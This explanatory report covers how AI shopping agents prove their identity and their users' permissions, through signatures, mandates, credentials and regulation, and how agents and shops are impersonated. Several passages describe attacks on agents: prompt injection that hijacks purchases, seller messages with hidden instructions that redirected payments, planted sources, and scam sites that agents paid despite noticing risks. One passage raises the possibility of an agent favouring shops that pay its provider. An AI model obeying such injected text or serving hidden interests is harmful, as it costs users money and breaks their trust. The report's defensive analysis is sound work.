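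Under ANS, a company registers an agent with a registration authority. To check that the company controls its domain, the authority asks it to place a random value on its website or in its domain records. The authority then issues a certificate that ties the agent's version number to the domain, and records the registration in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. The company has to register again whenever it changes the agent's software.

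This basic registration wouldn't stop the $50,000 fraud, because it too proves only control of a domain, and the attacker controls the look-alike domain. The parts of ANS that would help are optional. An agent's registration can include a Legal Entity Identifier, a company code from the system that GLEIF oversees, which the payer could compare with the code on its contract with the supplier. The log might also help, since a registration dated yesterday would look odd for a supplier of ten years.

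The version numbers have a similar gap. Courtney and colleagues worry about a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its AI model. Their log proves which version the supplier declared and when, but a supplier that changes the model without declaring it would still have a valid entry. They list proving what software is actually running as future work.

### Agent cards for dealings between agents

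Dana's agent may bargain with a shop's sales agent without using a web page. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, is a common format for such exchanges. Each agent has an agent card, a file that lists its name, provider, address and what it can do. The provider can sign the card, much as an agent signs a web request, so that others can detect changes to it.

Checking that signature would not be enough for Dana's agent, because cards are public and an impostor can copy the shop's card with its valid signature. Her agent therefore also has to compare the address on the card with the one it is connected to. The impostor can also write a new card in the shop's name and sign it with his own key, so her agent needs a trustworthy source for the shop's key. Courtney and colleagues note that Agent2Agent leaves open who an agent is and whether to trust it. ANS would supply a version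 of the card with a receipt from its public log. Two registered agents would also exchange certificates when they connect, so that each could check the other.

The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) is a separate draft for Web Bot Auth, despite the similar name. Its card would state an agent's identity, its purpose, and how often to expect its requests. A shop could read the card before deciding whether to admit an unfamiliar agent, although the agent's provider writes the description of its purpose.

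### Adoption in 2026

Meunier and Major's draft of the standard became an official document of the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group on September 1, 2026, but other engineers can still change it. Companies began using earlier versions long before that. Corral and colleagues reported in August 2025 that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was signing its requests. According to Lohe and Allen, American Express also plans to build on Web Bot Auth.

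Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October and expected the number to double within months (PYMNTS, *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce*, 2026). In November it extended a programme of live tests to companies that accept payments. More than 50 joined in Asia and the Pacific, including Adyen, Stripe and Rakuten Card (FinWave Japan, *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大*, 2026). More than 85 joined in Europe, where more than 40 banks had already joined (medianet, *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister*, 2026). Both groups are testing how to recognise trusted agents, so many shops probably can't recognise them yet. These figures don't measure how many purchases arrive with a valid signature.

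Signatures travel in the headers of any web request, so unlike the commerce protocols that hand a shop's checkout to an agent, they also work on a shop's ordinary pages, where most agent orders in Forter's network arrive. Muse places many of those orders but didn't identify itself on Loosemore's site. If Meta made Muse sign every request, that would help shops recognize agents at checkout more than dozens of smaller partners could.

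ANS is at an earlier stage. In April 2026 it was an individual proposal that no IETF working group had adopted. GoDaddy, a domain-name company that employs one of the proposal's authors, had released an early version of the service by November 2025, according to Huang's *Analysis of Agent Name Service Frameworks*.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Meunier and Major are blunt about how little their protocol proves. A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. For the five facts that a shop might want to know about Dana's order, the result is this:

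| Fact | Web Bot Auth signature | Visa's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Is the caller automated? | Yes, if the signer uses the scheme as intended | Yes |
| Which provider runs it? | Whoever controls the address, which the shop may or may not recognise | An agent that Visa has approved |
| Who is the principal? | Not covered | Details about the consumer, if she agrees to share them |
| What has the principal permitted? | Not covered | Whether the agent has come to browse or to pay, but not Dana's colour or price limit |
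| Who else has a stake in the choice? | Not covered | Not covered |

The second row is weaker than it looks, because a provider with a bad record can abandon its address and set up another, just as it can drop a brand name. The protocol has no mechanism to prevent this. Registration makes a fresh start harder if the registry checks the company behind the new address. For the third and fourth rows, the shop needs a delegation credential, a signed record of what Dana has allowed. Neither scheme can establish the last row, the agent's loyalty to Dana.

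### Who decides which agents count

With Web Bot Auth, anyone with a domain can publish a key and start signing requests without permission from Visa, Cloudflare or the IETF. This makes it easier for small providers to use than address lists, which favour companies that can afford their own blocks of addresses. A signature only identifies an agent, so the shop still has to decide whether to let it in, and many shops will leave that decision to Cloudflare or a card network.

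Perplexity warned of "a two-tiered internet" in which access depends on whether infrastructure companies have approved a person's tools. Perplexity had an interest in this argument, having just lost Cloudflare's approval. Still, Cloudflare made the accusation, judged the evidence and enforced the result on its customers' sites. It also employs one of the Web Bot Auth draft's two authors and checks signatures for Visa's protocol. In Cloudflare's defense, its customers asked for help keeping bots out and can choose a different filter. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity raises the related question of whether a platform may insist that agents identify themselves.

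ANS's designers want to avoid dependence on a single gatekeeper, so any organisation could run a registration authority, and rival services could rate the agents. In the early phase, though, one company may run both the authority and the log. Courtney and colleagues concede that if that company were compromised, it could forge entries with no independent check, and they propose publishing fingerprints of the log on a separate ledger. GoDaddy also has a commercial interest in ANS, because it sells domain names and every ANS agent needs one. It has pledged to hand the service to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, according to *GoDaddy Pledges to Submit ANS Service to Linux Foundation*.

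Small providers stand to lose most if shops admit only registered agents. Lohe and Allen imagine a shop that turns away most automated traffic but admits agents registered with Visa or Mastercard. That shop would refuse an honest, unregistered agent from a two-person company even if the agent had a valid signature. Using the invented figures from the coffee-and-trademarks comparison, the shop would often do better to run its $4 check on an unregistered agent than to refuse it, as long as the check works and the shop earns more than $4 on a coat. Shops that can't check cheaply will probably block unregistered agents.

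Someone who runs an agent on a home computer also faces a privacy problem. Muse's signature would hide Dana among its millions of users, but a domain with only one user identifies that user at every shop the agent visits. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people for this reason. The user could regain some privacy by renting space on a platform that signs for thousands of small agents, but the shop would then judge him together with the platform and all its other customers.

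## How can an agent prove whom it acts for and what it may do?

Because a signed request doesn't prove whom an agent acts for or what it may do, the agent also needs a delegation credential, a permission from its principal that a stranger can check. For Dana's coat, the shop would want evidence of four things:

1. Dana is a real person, or, for a business order, the principal is a real company.
2. She gave authority to this agent, and not just to some agent from the same provider.
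3. Her limits cover this order.
4. She hasn't withdrawn her permission since.

No single party can vouch for all four. Dana's bank or government can confirm that she exists, but only Dana can say what she allowed, and she can change her mind right after the shop checks.

### Tokens for the permission, IDs for the agent

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build on a system that most people already use. When Dana signs in to a shop with her Google account, Google checks who she is and gives the shop a signed statement, called an ID token. Their design adds two more tokens:

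| Token | What it contains |
|---|---|
| User ID token | Who Dana is, as in an ordinary login |
| Agent ID token | A unique identifier for the agent and, optionally, its abilities and weaknesses |
| Delegation token | Fingerprints of the other two tokens, what the agent may do, and when the permission expires or where to check that it still holds |

Dana signs the delegation token herself. Because it includes the fingerprints, nobody can attach her permission to a different agent without the shop noticing.

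Writing down the permission is the harder problem. If Dana types "a navy coat for $200 or less", her limit appears only in her instructions to the agent, and a hostile web page might trick the agent into ignoring it. South and colleagues propose that an AI model translate her words into machine-readable rules for her to review. They prefer rules about resources, such as which sites or cards the agent can use, because ordinary software can enforce these even after someone has tricked the agent. They concede that the translation may be wrong and that people may miss the error. Asking for approval more often can make this worse, since people who see too many requests stop reading them. The design also creates a privacy risk, because the company that runs the login service could see every shop the agent visits.

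*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) focuses on telling one agent from another. Each ID belongs to an instance, roughly one chat session. A Muse signature would show that Meta's software sent the order, while an instance ID would show that the order came from the session Dana started. The ID could also link to information such as past incidents.

A shop can rely on an ID only if nobody has altered it, the stated issuer really issued it, it belongs to this instance and isn't a copy, and the shop trusts the issuer. Even then, a user may have lent the ID to someone else, or its information may be out of date. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the published description of the system. They are cautious about where to use IDs, and suggest that payment services could slow down agents without one but not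 shut them out.

### The coat under signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the idea to shopping. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, whose working groups now develop it. AP2's delegation credentials are called mandates. The current version, described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay.

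Suppose that Dana's agent and the coat shop both support AP2, and that Dana wants the agent to buy the coat while she is asleep. AP2's *Flow Examples* set out the steps:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the navy coat in medium and two acceptable shops. The payment mandate allows up to $200 on one of her cards.
2. A screen that the AI model doesn't control shows Dana the drafts. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them. The mandates name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
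3. That night the agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout for the coat at $180.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, one accepting this checkout and one authorising $180 to this shop. Both contain a fingerprint of the checkout.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates, open and closed, to the credential provider, which could be the digital wallet that holds her card. The wallet checks the signatures and the limit, and returns a payment token for this purchase.
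6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the coat is one Dana approved and starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor then sign receipts.

Nobody except the agent needs the whole picture:

| Party | What it sees | What it doesn't need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's agent | Her instructions, both mandates and the cart | Her full card number |
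| The shop | The coat, the part of her permission that covers it, and a payment token | Her $200 limit, and the other shop she would have accepted |
| The wallet and card network | The $180, the shop's name and the $200 limit | What she bought |
| Her bank | The charge, possibly with the payment mandate and a note that an agent was involved | What she bought |

The separation is weaker if one company has two of these roles. A shop that processes its own payments could see Dana's limit and might be tempted to price the coat at $199.

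If Dana is awake, she can instead approve the finished cart, and her signature covers this coat at this price. Muse already asks before it buys, but under AP2 the shop would receive proof of her approval.

The strength of that proof depends on whose key made "Dana's" signature. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer such as her bank gives her a credential that she keeps on her phone, and the shop trusts the issuer to ensure nothing is signed without her consent. In the other, the agent provider signs for her, and the shop trusts the provider. Under the second arrangement, a shop in a dispute with Dana would have Meta's signed statement that she agreed. That is still better evidence than a record of a browser filling in a form, but Meta might have an interest in the outcome.

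### When the price is over the limit

Now suppose shipping brings the total to $215. The agent can sign a closed payment mandate for $215, but the wallet checks it against the $200 limit and returns a signed error instead of the token the shop needs to charge her.

One kind of error ends the attempt, while another lets the agent ask Dana to approve the $215 herself. AP2 doesn't specify which applies to an order over the limit, so two wallets might treat the same order differently.

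The wrong colour is harder to catch because the wallet doesn't see what is in the cart. The shop has to check the colour, even though it profits from the sale. A careless or dishonest shop could skip the check, but it would then have trouble in a dispute, where the fingerprints allow someone to compare the two mandates and check everything again. AP2 leaves the procedure for such disputes to others.

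A limit can also fail because the agent uses it twice. If Dana's agent buys a $180 coat from each of two shops, each payment is within a $200 limit on single payments, but Dana has spent $360. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a separate limit on total spending for mandates that an agent may reuse, but someone has to track the total. For a mandate meant to be used once, AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* makes the agent's own software mainly responsible for preventing a second purchase. The software must wait for a rejection before it tries another shop. Wallets and card networks may refuse overlapping orders but don't have to. *Provable Authority* (2026), a rival design for companies, deducts the amount from the agent's remaining limit before issuing a single-use credential.

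### Verifiable Intent, EMVCo and Know Your Agent

Three other projects address parts of the same problem. Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026, having developed it with Google to work with AP2 and other protocols (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). It specifies only the credential's format, not how the parties exchange messages or settle disputes.

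Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes three layers of signatures. A credential provider, such as a bank, signs a credential for Dana's device that lasts about a year. Her device signs her instructions to the agent. If she won't be there to confirm the purchase, those instructions last between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent then signs the final purchase and has about five minutes to complete it. The main difference from AP2 is that the chain always starts with the credential provider, so the agent provider can't sign on Dana's behalf.

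The specification lets software enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant, but it includes brand, colour and size only for information. If Dana's permission describes the coat only in words, the record would help her show afterwards that she had asked for navy, but it wouldn't block the purchase of the black one.

EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical standards for card payments, is working on permissions that stay in force over time. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of someone who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Three purchases may fit the budget and a fourth may exceed it, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. A signature from the start of the month can't show how much is left. EMVCo (2026) therefore proposed "Intent Services" in a draft framework on September 1. These would be shared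 records where banks, merchants and others could register a consumer's permission and check its current state before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo presents them as a complement to Verifiable Intent. They would also leave a few organizations holding a log of people's standing instructions, so it matters who is allowed to see the records.

"Know Your Agent" concerns an agent's identity rather than what it is permitted to do. The name echoes "know your customer", the identity checks that banks must make. On September 10, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International announced a joint framework for identifying and verifying shopping agents. The framework is meant to let card networks and digital wallets recognise each other's trusted agents while keeping their own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust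 framework* (2026). EMVCo has said only that it may work on the subject later.

| Project | What it would show | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | What the principal allowed, and that this purchase fits | Version 0.2, now with the FIDO Alliance |
| Verifiable Intent | The same, starting from a credential provider | Draft 0.1 |
| EMVCo framework | Whether a lasting permission still holds and what remains of the budget | Draft, with public comments until September 30 |
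| Know Your Agent | Which agent is involved and whether someone has checked it | Development began in September |

A shop could use all four together, and may have to. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to become the standard, because probably none will. There is little to use yet. Lumar (2026), which rates websites' readiness for agents, found no verified outside business running AP2 in production by late July.

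### Proving a fact without giving a name

The mandates hide Dana's spending limit from the shop through selective disclosure, which means proving one statement from a signed document without showing the rest. It is useful well beyond prices. Suppose the shopper in Lyon has her agent order a case of wine, and the seller must know that she is over 18 but has no need for her date of birth. AP2 and Verifiable Intent both use a credential format called SD-JWT, which works like this:

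1. The issuer, here a government office, lists facts about her, including her name, her date of birth and "over 18: yes".
2. It adds a random value to each fact, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and signs the list of fingerprints.
3. She or her agent sends the seller the signed list, plus the "over 18" fact and its random value.
4. The seller computes the fingerprint of that pair and finds it on the list. The other fingerprints tell the seller nothing.

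The random values prevent guessing. Without them, a seller could compute the fingerprint of every birth date in the past century, fewer than 37,000 in all, and see which one is on the list.

The seller can also stop others from using a copied proof by asking for a fresh signature from a key named in the credential. Whoever shows the proof must then control the shopper's key or one she has authorised. IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2026), a draft standard, leaves this step optional.

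The method can reveal only the facts that the issuer chose to list, so if a credential has her date of birth but no "over 18" entry, she has to reveal the date to prove her age. Two sellers who compare records can also see that they received the same signed list, unless she uses a new copy each time. The seller still needs an address to deliver the wine, so hiding a name is most useful before a purchase, when an agent is asking about prices or stock, or for purchases that need no delivery.

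For a business buyer, the statement might be "a registered company whose agent may spend $5,000". This takes two issuers, because a company register can confirm that the company exists, but only the company can set its agent's limit. The seller must be able to tell that both proofs concern the same company, or an agent could combine one firm's registration with another firm's higher limit. If both credentials contain the same key, the seller can check this without learning whose key it is.

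### The European identity wallet

The reliability of a proof of age depends on its issuer, and the European Union is giving legal force to certificates from some issuers. Regulation 2024/1183 requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app in which people and companies can keep official credentials and disclose them selectively. A certificate in the wallet from a specially supervised issuer has the same legal effect as one on paper.

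The regulation also protects the buyer by requiring a business that wants data from the wallet to register and identify itself to the user. The business can't refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires it to know the customer's identity. The largest online platforms will have to accept the wallet from users who want to log in with it, but a small wine shop won't have to.

The wallet shows who the shopper is, but the regulation doesn't make it a record of what her agent may do. It also requires her to approve each disclosure, which she can't do while asleep. She could still use the wallet once, in advance, to sign a mandate. Electronic signatures made with it are free for private purposes and count as handwritten ones, so the signed mandate would be strong evidence that she had agreed to it. The technical obstacle looks small, because AP2's arrangement with an outside issuer uses the same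 standard for presenting credentials as the European wallets. Shops and wallet makers would still have to agree on the mandate's format.

### Companies, real and hollow

A company can't approve an order with a fingerprint as a person can, so the seller needs proof that the company exists, that a particular employee may commit it, and that this employee authorised the agent. GLEIF offers a digital version of its company code to prove the first two. A company that holds one can issue signed credentials to staff such as a purchasing manager, who could then sign a mandate for an agent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate wallet for businesses, which would give companies a similar tool.

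*Provable Authority* proposes checking human employees and agents against the same company record. The company would then need only one set of limits, so if it halved its purchasing department's spending limit, the change would also apply to the department's agents.

None of this helps much if the company is a shell. In Birch's example, the chain starts with a shell company, yet every signature can be genuine. GLEIF's records name the parent companies that include a firm in their accounts, not the people who control it. Official registers of owners also have gaps. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it. A $5,000 spending limit shows what the agent may spend, not whether the company has the money, so a seller who ships on credit would still want a deposit, a guarantee or a trading history.

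### Agents that hire other agents

Dana's agent might pass part of the job to another agent that specialises in haggling. The safe rule is that an agent can pass on no more permission than it has. If Dana allowed her agent to spend up to $200 on a coat from either of two shops within 24 hours, it could allow the haggling agent to spend up to $190 at one shop within an hour, but never $250. The shop would check each signature in turn and confirm that no permission exceeds the one before it.

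That check doesn't limit total spending. If the agent hires two hagglers and lets each spend up to $190, both chains are valid and Dana could end up with two coats. Someone has to subtract each purchase from a shared budget, as with the groceries.

The limits may also change meaning when one agent passes them to another, particularly if the agents talk in ordinary language. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent restate the limits as precise rules for its own systems, and that the first agent or the user approve and log those rules. Their example is an accounting agent that receives a request for financial data and replies with the exact columns it will read. In AP2, passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another is possible in principle, but the current version does not cover it.

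Chan and colleagues propose linking each agent's ID to the ID of the agent that created it, so that investigators can find the original user if something goes wrong. In their example, a user's agent starts many others, run by different companies, to make scam calls. The police could follow the links from any one call back to the first agent and its user. But a user can break the chain by copying instructions into a new session by hand, or by choosing a company that issues no IDs.

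### Withdrawing a permission

Suppose a company dismisses its purchasing manager and, at 9:05 a.m., cancels the mandates she signed. A seller that downloads the list of cancelled credentials every 12 hours, and last did so at 9:04 a.m., may keep accepting her agent's orders until 9:04 p.m. The company may have to pay for those orders if the seller had good reason to think the agent was still authorised.

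Checking every order against a live service would close most of this gap, but it would reveal every purchase to the service and stop sales whenever the service was down. An earlier draft, IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2025), made the check optional. *Provable Authority* makes it part of every decision to rely on a credential and takes the age of the answer into account. A seller could then require an answer less than a minute old for a $5,000 order but accept one from the day before for a $50 order.

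A short lifetime also limits how long a cancelled permission can be used, without requiring any service. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, and the mandates in its examples last one hour. Verifiable Intent's 30-day period is more convenient for someone waiting for a price to drop, but a cancelled permission could stay usable for weeks if nobody checks whether it is still valid. Shared records like EMVCo's would matter most for these longer permissions.

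### Valid signatures on a bad purchase

Published security analyses focus mostly on weaknesses in the agent rather than in the cryptography. Web pages and messages can contain hidden instructions that take over an AI model, an attack known as prompt injection. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested a prototype built on an earlier version of AP2, warns that such attacks could lead to fraudulent purchases and leaks of payment data. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) examined the Agent2Agent protocol, which AP2 can extend, and found permissions that were too broad or lasted too long, and missing steps for user consent. AP2's mandates address several of these problems, at least for payments.

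AP2's designers also assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection. They treat every agent as a possible attacker, so ordinary software has to show Dana the mandate and check the limits. A hijacked agent can then waste no more than $200 of her money, and only at a shop she approved. This seems the right approach, but the protection depends on the limits. Someone who approves "any shop, up to $2,000" to avoid being asked again loses most of it.

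Even with tight limits and an honest agent, the signatures don't prove that the agent understood Dana. Fourez asks how we can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more", but Verifiable Intent shows only whether the purchase was within the limits Dana signed. Suppose she asked for a coat warm enough for January in Ohio, and the agent picked a thin one and wrote its product code into the mandate. If she approved it without reading carefully, every check would still succeed. AP2 has the agent restate its understanding of her request before she signs, which should catch some of these mistakes if she reads it.

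They also don't prove that the agent serves only her. The mandate has no field for naming anyone else who gains from the choice, so the agent could pick the more expensive of two approved shops because that shop pays Meta a fee, and still stay within every limit.

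## How are agents and businesses impersonated, and what limits it?

A signed mandate can stop Dana's agent from spending more than $200 or buying from a shop she didn't approve. But if an approved shop is fake, a criminal can still get her money even when every signature is valid. Impersonation means posing as another person, business or agent, or falsely claiming to act for one. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). Shopping agents give criminals more opportunities for impersonation, since a criminal could pass off a script as Muse when dealing with a shop, or trick Muse into buying from a fake website.

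### Borrowed agent names

A criminal can benefit from calling a script "Muse" if shops let Muse past their bot filters. Search engines have had this problem for years: other people's bots use the name Googlebot, so Google tells site owners how to check whether a visitor is really its crawler. A shop that relaxes its checks for a false Muse and ships a coat bought with a stolen card bears the loss. If it then blocks everything that uses the name Muse, it also shuts out Muse's honest users.

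Outsiders can rarely verify reports of such traffic, because the evidence is in private server logs, as in the dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity. Any count of fake agents from a company that sells bot filters therefore deserves caution. (That dispute concerned the opposite disguise, an agent posing as a person's browser, which Amazon also alleges of Perplexity's Comet.)

Signatures would expose a false Muse only if the genuine one signed all its requests.

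### False shops and connectors

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a fake shop, posing as the supermarket chain ALDI, that anyone in Australia could have reached through Google. The top sponsored listing in a search for a television on wheels offered one for A$124.25. It linked to a page that redirected after about a second to another address ending in ".shop". The site there used ALDI's name and displayed fake stock counters and trust seals. ALDI sold no such television, as Google's own AI summary correctly stated. The paper's screenshots are good evidence that the shop existed and that Google carried its advertisement, but they don't show whether anyone lost money.

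An agent can also mistake someone else's software for a company's own. Agents reach email accounts and other services through connectors, small programs that almost anyone can publish. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that a connector using the name of the email service Postmark was secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the program. Earlier versions had not done this, and Koi noticed the change after an update. Other people could inspect the published code, so the copying is well documented. Koi's estimate that the connector affected hundreds of organisations is much weaker, because Koi extrapolated it from download numbers and sells protection against such software.

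### How often agents fall for scam sites

Wu and colleagues also measured how shopping agents behave on sites like the false ALDI. They built working copies of 363 reported scam websites on their own computers, so no real money was at stake, and added 53 legitimate sites for comparison. They gave agents running on six AI models ordinary requests, such as booking a rental or buying a product. The researchers counted an agent as deceived if it took the last step, such as paying or entering a password, regardless of what it told the user afterwards.

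| Model | Deceived, all scam sites | Deceived, sites imitating a brand or authority | Deceived, sites selling goods that never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 10% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 11% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 11% | 27% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 13% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 23% | 49% |

Every model did better against imitations than against shops that take the money and send nothing. This may be because an agent can compare an imitation with the brand it copies, but has no such reference for a shop with an invented name.

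The agents were much more careful with secrets than with money. They went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet. In 45% of the cases where an agent was fooled, it had mentioned a specific risk before taking the last step. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private individual that wouldn't count towards the rental, and then paid it. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. Other agents on the same sites took the same request as a reason to stop.

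These rates probably differ from those on the open web. The researchers made sure each site showed a sign of the fraud before the last step, so that the agents had a fair chance to notice it, and they had to add that sign themselves on about half of the sites. Real scams may reveal less. Four of the six models are also the lighter, cheaper ones in their makers' ranges, and the study had no human comparison group.

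### Invented awards and experts

A seller can also use its own name and invent a connection to someone the buyer trusts. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* is a simulated market where customers' agents search for businesses, message the businesses' agents and make payments. Some sellers made false claims, such as "Michelin Guide featured", according to DIGIT. InfoQ (2025) reports that two small models, GPTOSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, paid more to sellers that used fake authority or claims of popularity. GPT-4o resisted these claims better, but all three models sent every payment to the dishonest seller when it hid instructions in its messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. These models are now old, so the test is stronger evidence that models differ than of how today's agents would behave.

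Fake experts raise the same problem in product recommendations. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave AI models product descriptions with invented clinical trials and dermatologists' endorsements. These claims influenced the models' recommendations so strongly that the study calls on platforms to develop ways to check them.

Asking an agent to consult several sources may not help. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes a test in which three planted sources (an institution's briefing, a forum discussion and a news article) recommend the same product without citing one another, so they look to an agent like independent confirmation. In another version, a fake medical journal publishes a review by experts with fabricated credentials.

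### Checking that a shop is genuine

A careful buyer would get the shop's web address from somewhere other than the advertisement, such as an old receipt or the brand's official app. For an unfamiliar shop, the buyer could look up the company's registration, see how old the web address is, and check that the name on the bank account matches. Lists of known bad sites offer limited protection. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that Google Safe Browsing, which warns users about dangerous pages, flags fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average of 4.5 days.

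Agents rarely make such checks on their own. After the sign of fraud appeared, the agent opened a page with reviews, terms, contact details or company information in only 13 of the 492 cases where it was deceived. When the researchers explicitly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts. Hiding the site's address from the agents barely changed the results, which suggests they weren't relying on it much.

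Agents detect scam sites far better when they are told to check for them. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the models recognised 97% of the fakes, including 95% of the sites that had fooled them earlier. For three models, the researchers added a sentence to the user's request that warned that some sites may be scams and told the agent to check before paying or sharing details. The share of agents deceived fell by 24 percentage points, from about 25% to almost zero, while the task completion rate on legitimate sites fell by 3 points.

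Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how many shops are fake. Suppose an agent visits 1,000 shops, five of them fake, and loses $200 whenever one deceives it. The warning would prevent about 1.2 losses, saving $240, but would also cause about 30 legitimate purchases to fail. It would be worthwhile only if rescuing each failed purchase cost less than about $8. That seems likely if Dana just has to tap "yes", but less so if she has to start again.

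Asking the direct question before every purchase could cause more interruptions. Kimi K3 wrongly called 8% of the legitimate sites scams. At that rate, it would flag about 80 genuine shops along with the five fakes, and Dana would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Two models made no such mistakes, but the test had only 53 legitimate sites, so their true false-alarm rate could still be several percent.

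### False principals and cloned voices

In the railcar case, a man with a company's email address posed as its buyer. An AI agent can make the same false claim to hundreds of sellers at once. A seller who ships on credit loses the goods, and the impersonated company may receive the bill. Usually neither finds out until an invoice goes unpaid.

In an Italian fraud in February 2025, callers falsely claimed to act for the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked prominent business people for money to free kidnapped journalists. Some of those called also heard what sounded like Crosetto himself, apparently a voice cloned with AI. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. Crosetto made the fraud public after contacts told him about the calls, and the police traced the money and froze it. Fraudsters could just as easily use a cloned voice to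 pose as a shop's owner.

A seller's voice bot can pose as a human without imitating a real person. *Wired* got a Bland AI bot to do this in 2024. If a buyer is misled into believing that such a bot is a person named "Emma," there is no real Emma to complain or warn others.

### The US rule against impersonation

The FTC's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, 16 CFR Part 461, has applied since April 2024. It prohibits falsely posing in commerce as a business or government body, or as one of its officers, a term that includes employees and agents. It also prohibits misrepresenting an affiliation with one, including its endorsement or sponsorship. The falsehood must be material in both cases, meaning likely to affect a person's choice of goods or services or their conduct regarding them. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act also covers false affiliation, but it mainly helps competitors,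 while the FTC enforces its rule on behalf of the public.

The FTC's explanation in the Federal Register (2024) lists examples, including a website at "rnicrosoft.com", where the first two letters look like an "m", and an advertisement that poses as a business when people search for its services. A US version of the false ALDI shop would clearly break the rule. For agents, the results are less tidy:

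- A script that calls itself Muse probably misrepresents an affiliation with Meta. If only the shop's software reads the name, the FTC would still have to show that it was likely to affect a person's conduct.
- An agent that falsely claims to buy for a company breaks the rule if the claim is material. The same lie about Dana doesn't, because she isn't a business.
- An agent that really acts for a company but exceeds its spending limit is a matter for agency law, since the affiliation is real.
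- A synthetic voice that claims to be "Emma from ALDI" is covered, but one that claims to be Emma, a private seller, isn't.

The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to establish a violation. This matters for AI agents because they can make things up. If a shop's agent invents a partnership with a well-known bank, the shop may have broken the rule without meaning to. But to win civil penalties, the FTC must show that the violator knew the conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances implied such knowledge.

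The rule's main advantage is that it makes it easier for the FTC to get victims' money back. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the FTC's method of recovering money directly in federal court. Suing over a violation of the rule is faster than using the method that remained.

By late October 2026, the FTC had brought 14 enforcement actions and obtained over $80 million for consumers, according to Mendoza's *Fake FTC Websites Target Unsuspecting Consumers* (2026). Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026) reports that the agency had also secured the removal of 19 websites that imitated it. The money is about 2% of what people reported losing to imposters in 2025 alone. These totals don't separate out schemes that used AI, so they are little evidence of how well the rule works against such schemes.

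### Individuals, suppliers and advertising platforms

In March 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. According to the FTC, its chair at the time, Lina Khan, cited voice cloning as a reason. A second proposal would have made companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, someone would use for impersonation. That might have included a voice-cloning service that ignored a customer's obvious fraud.

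Supporters of an earlier version had argued that holding suppliers liable would help against foreign scammers, whom US courts can't easily reach but who use US payment processors and internet companies. Technology groups objected that it would force companies to police their customers and discourage useful products. In December 2024 the FTC announced that it would not proceed with supplier liability "at this time", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). It scheduled a hearing on the part about individuals for January 17, 2025. Two of the objectors, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, supported that part. The published rule still covers only governments and businesses.

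The FTC says the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices already prohibits impersonating an individual to cheat a buyer. Without a specific rule against it, though, the FTC lacks a faster way to recover victims' money.

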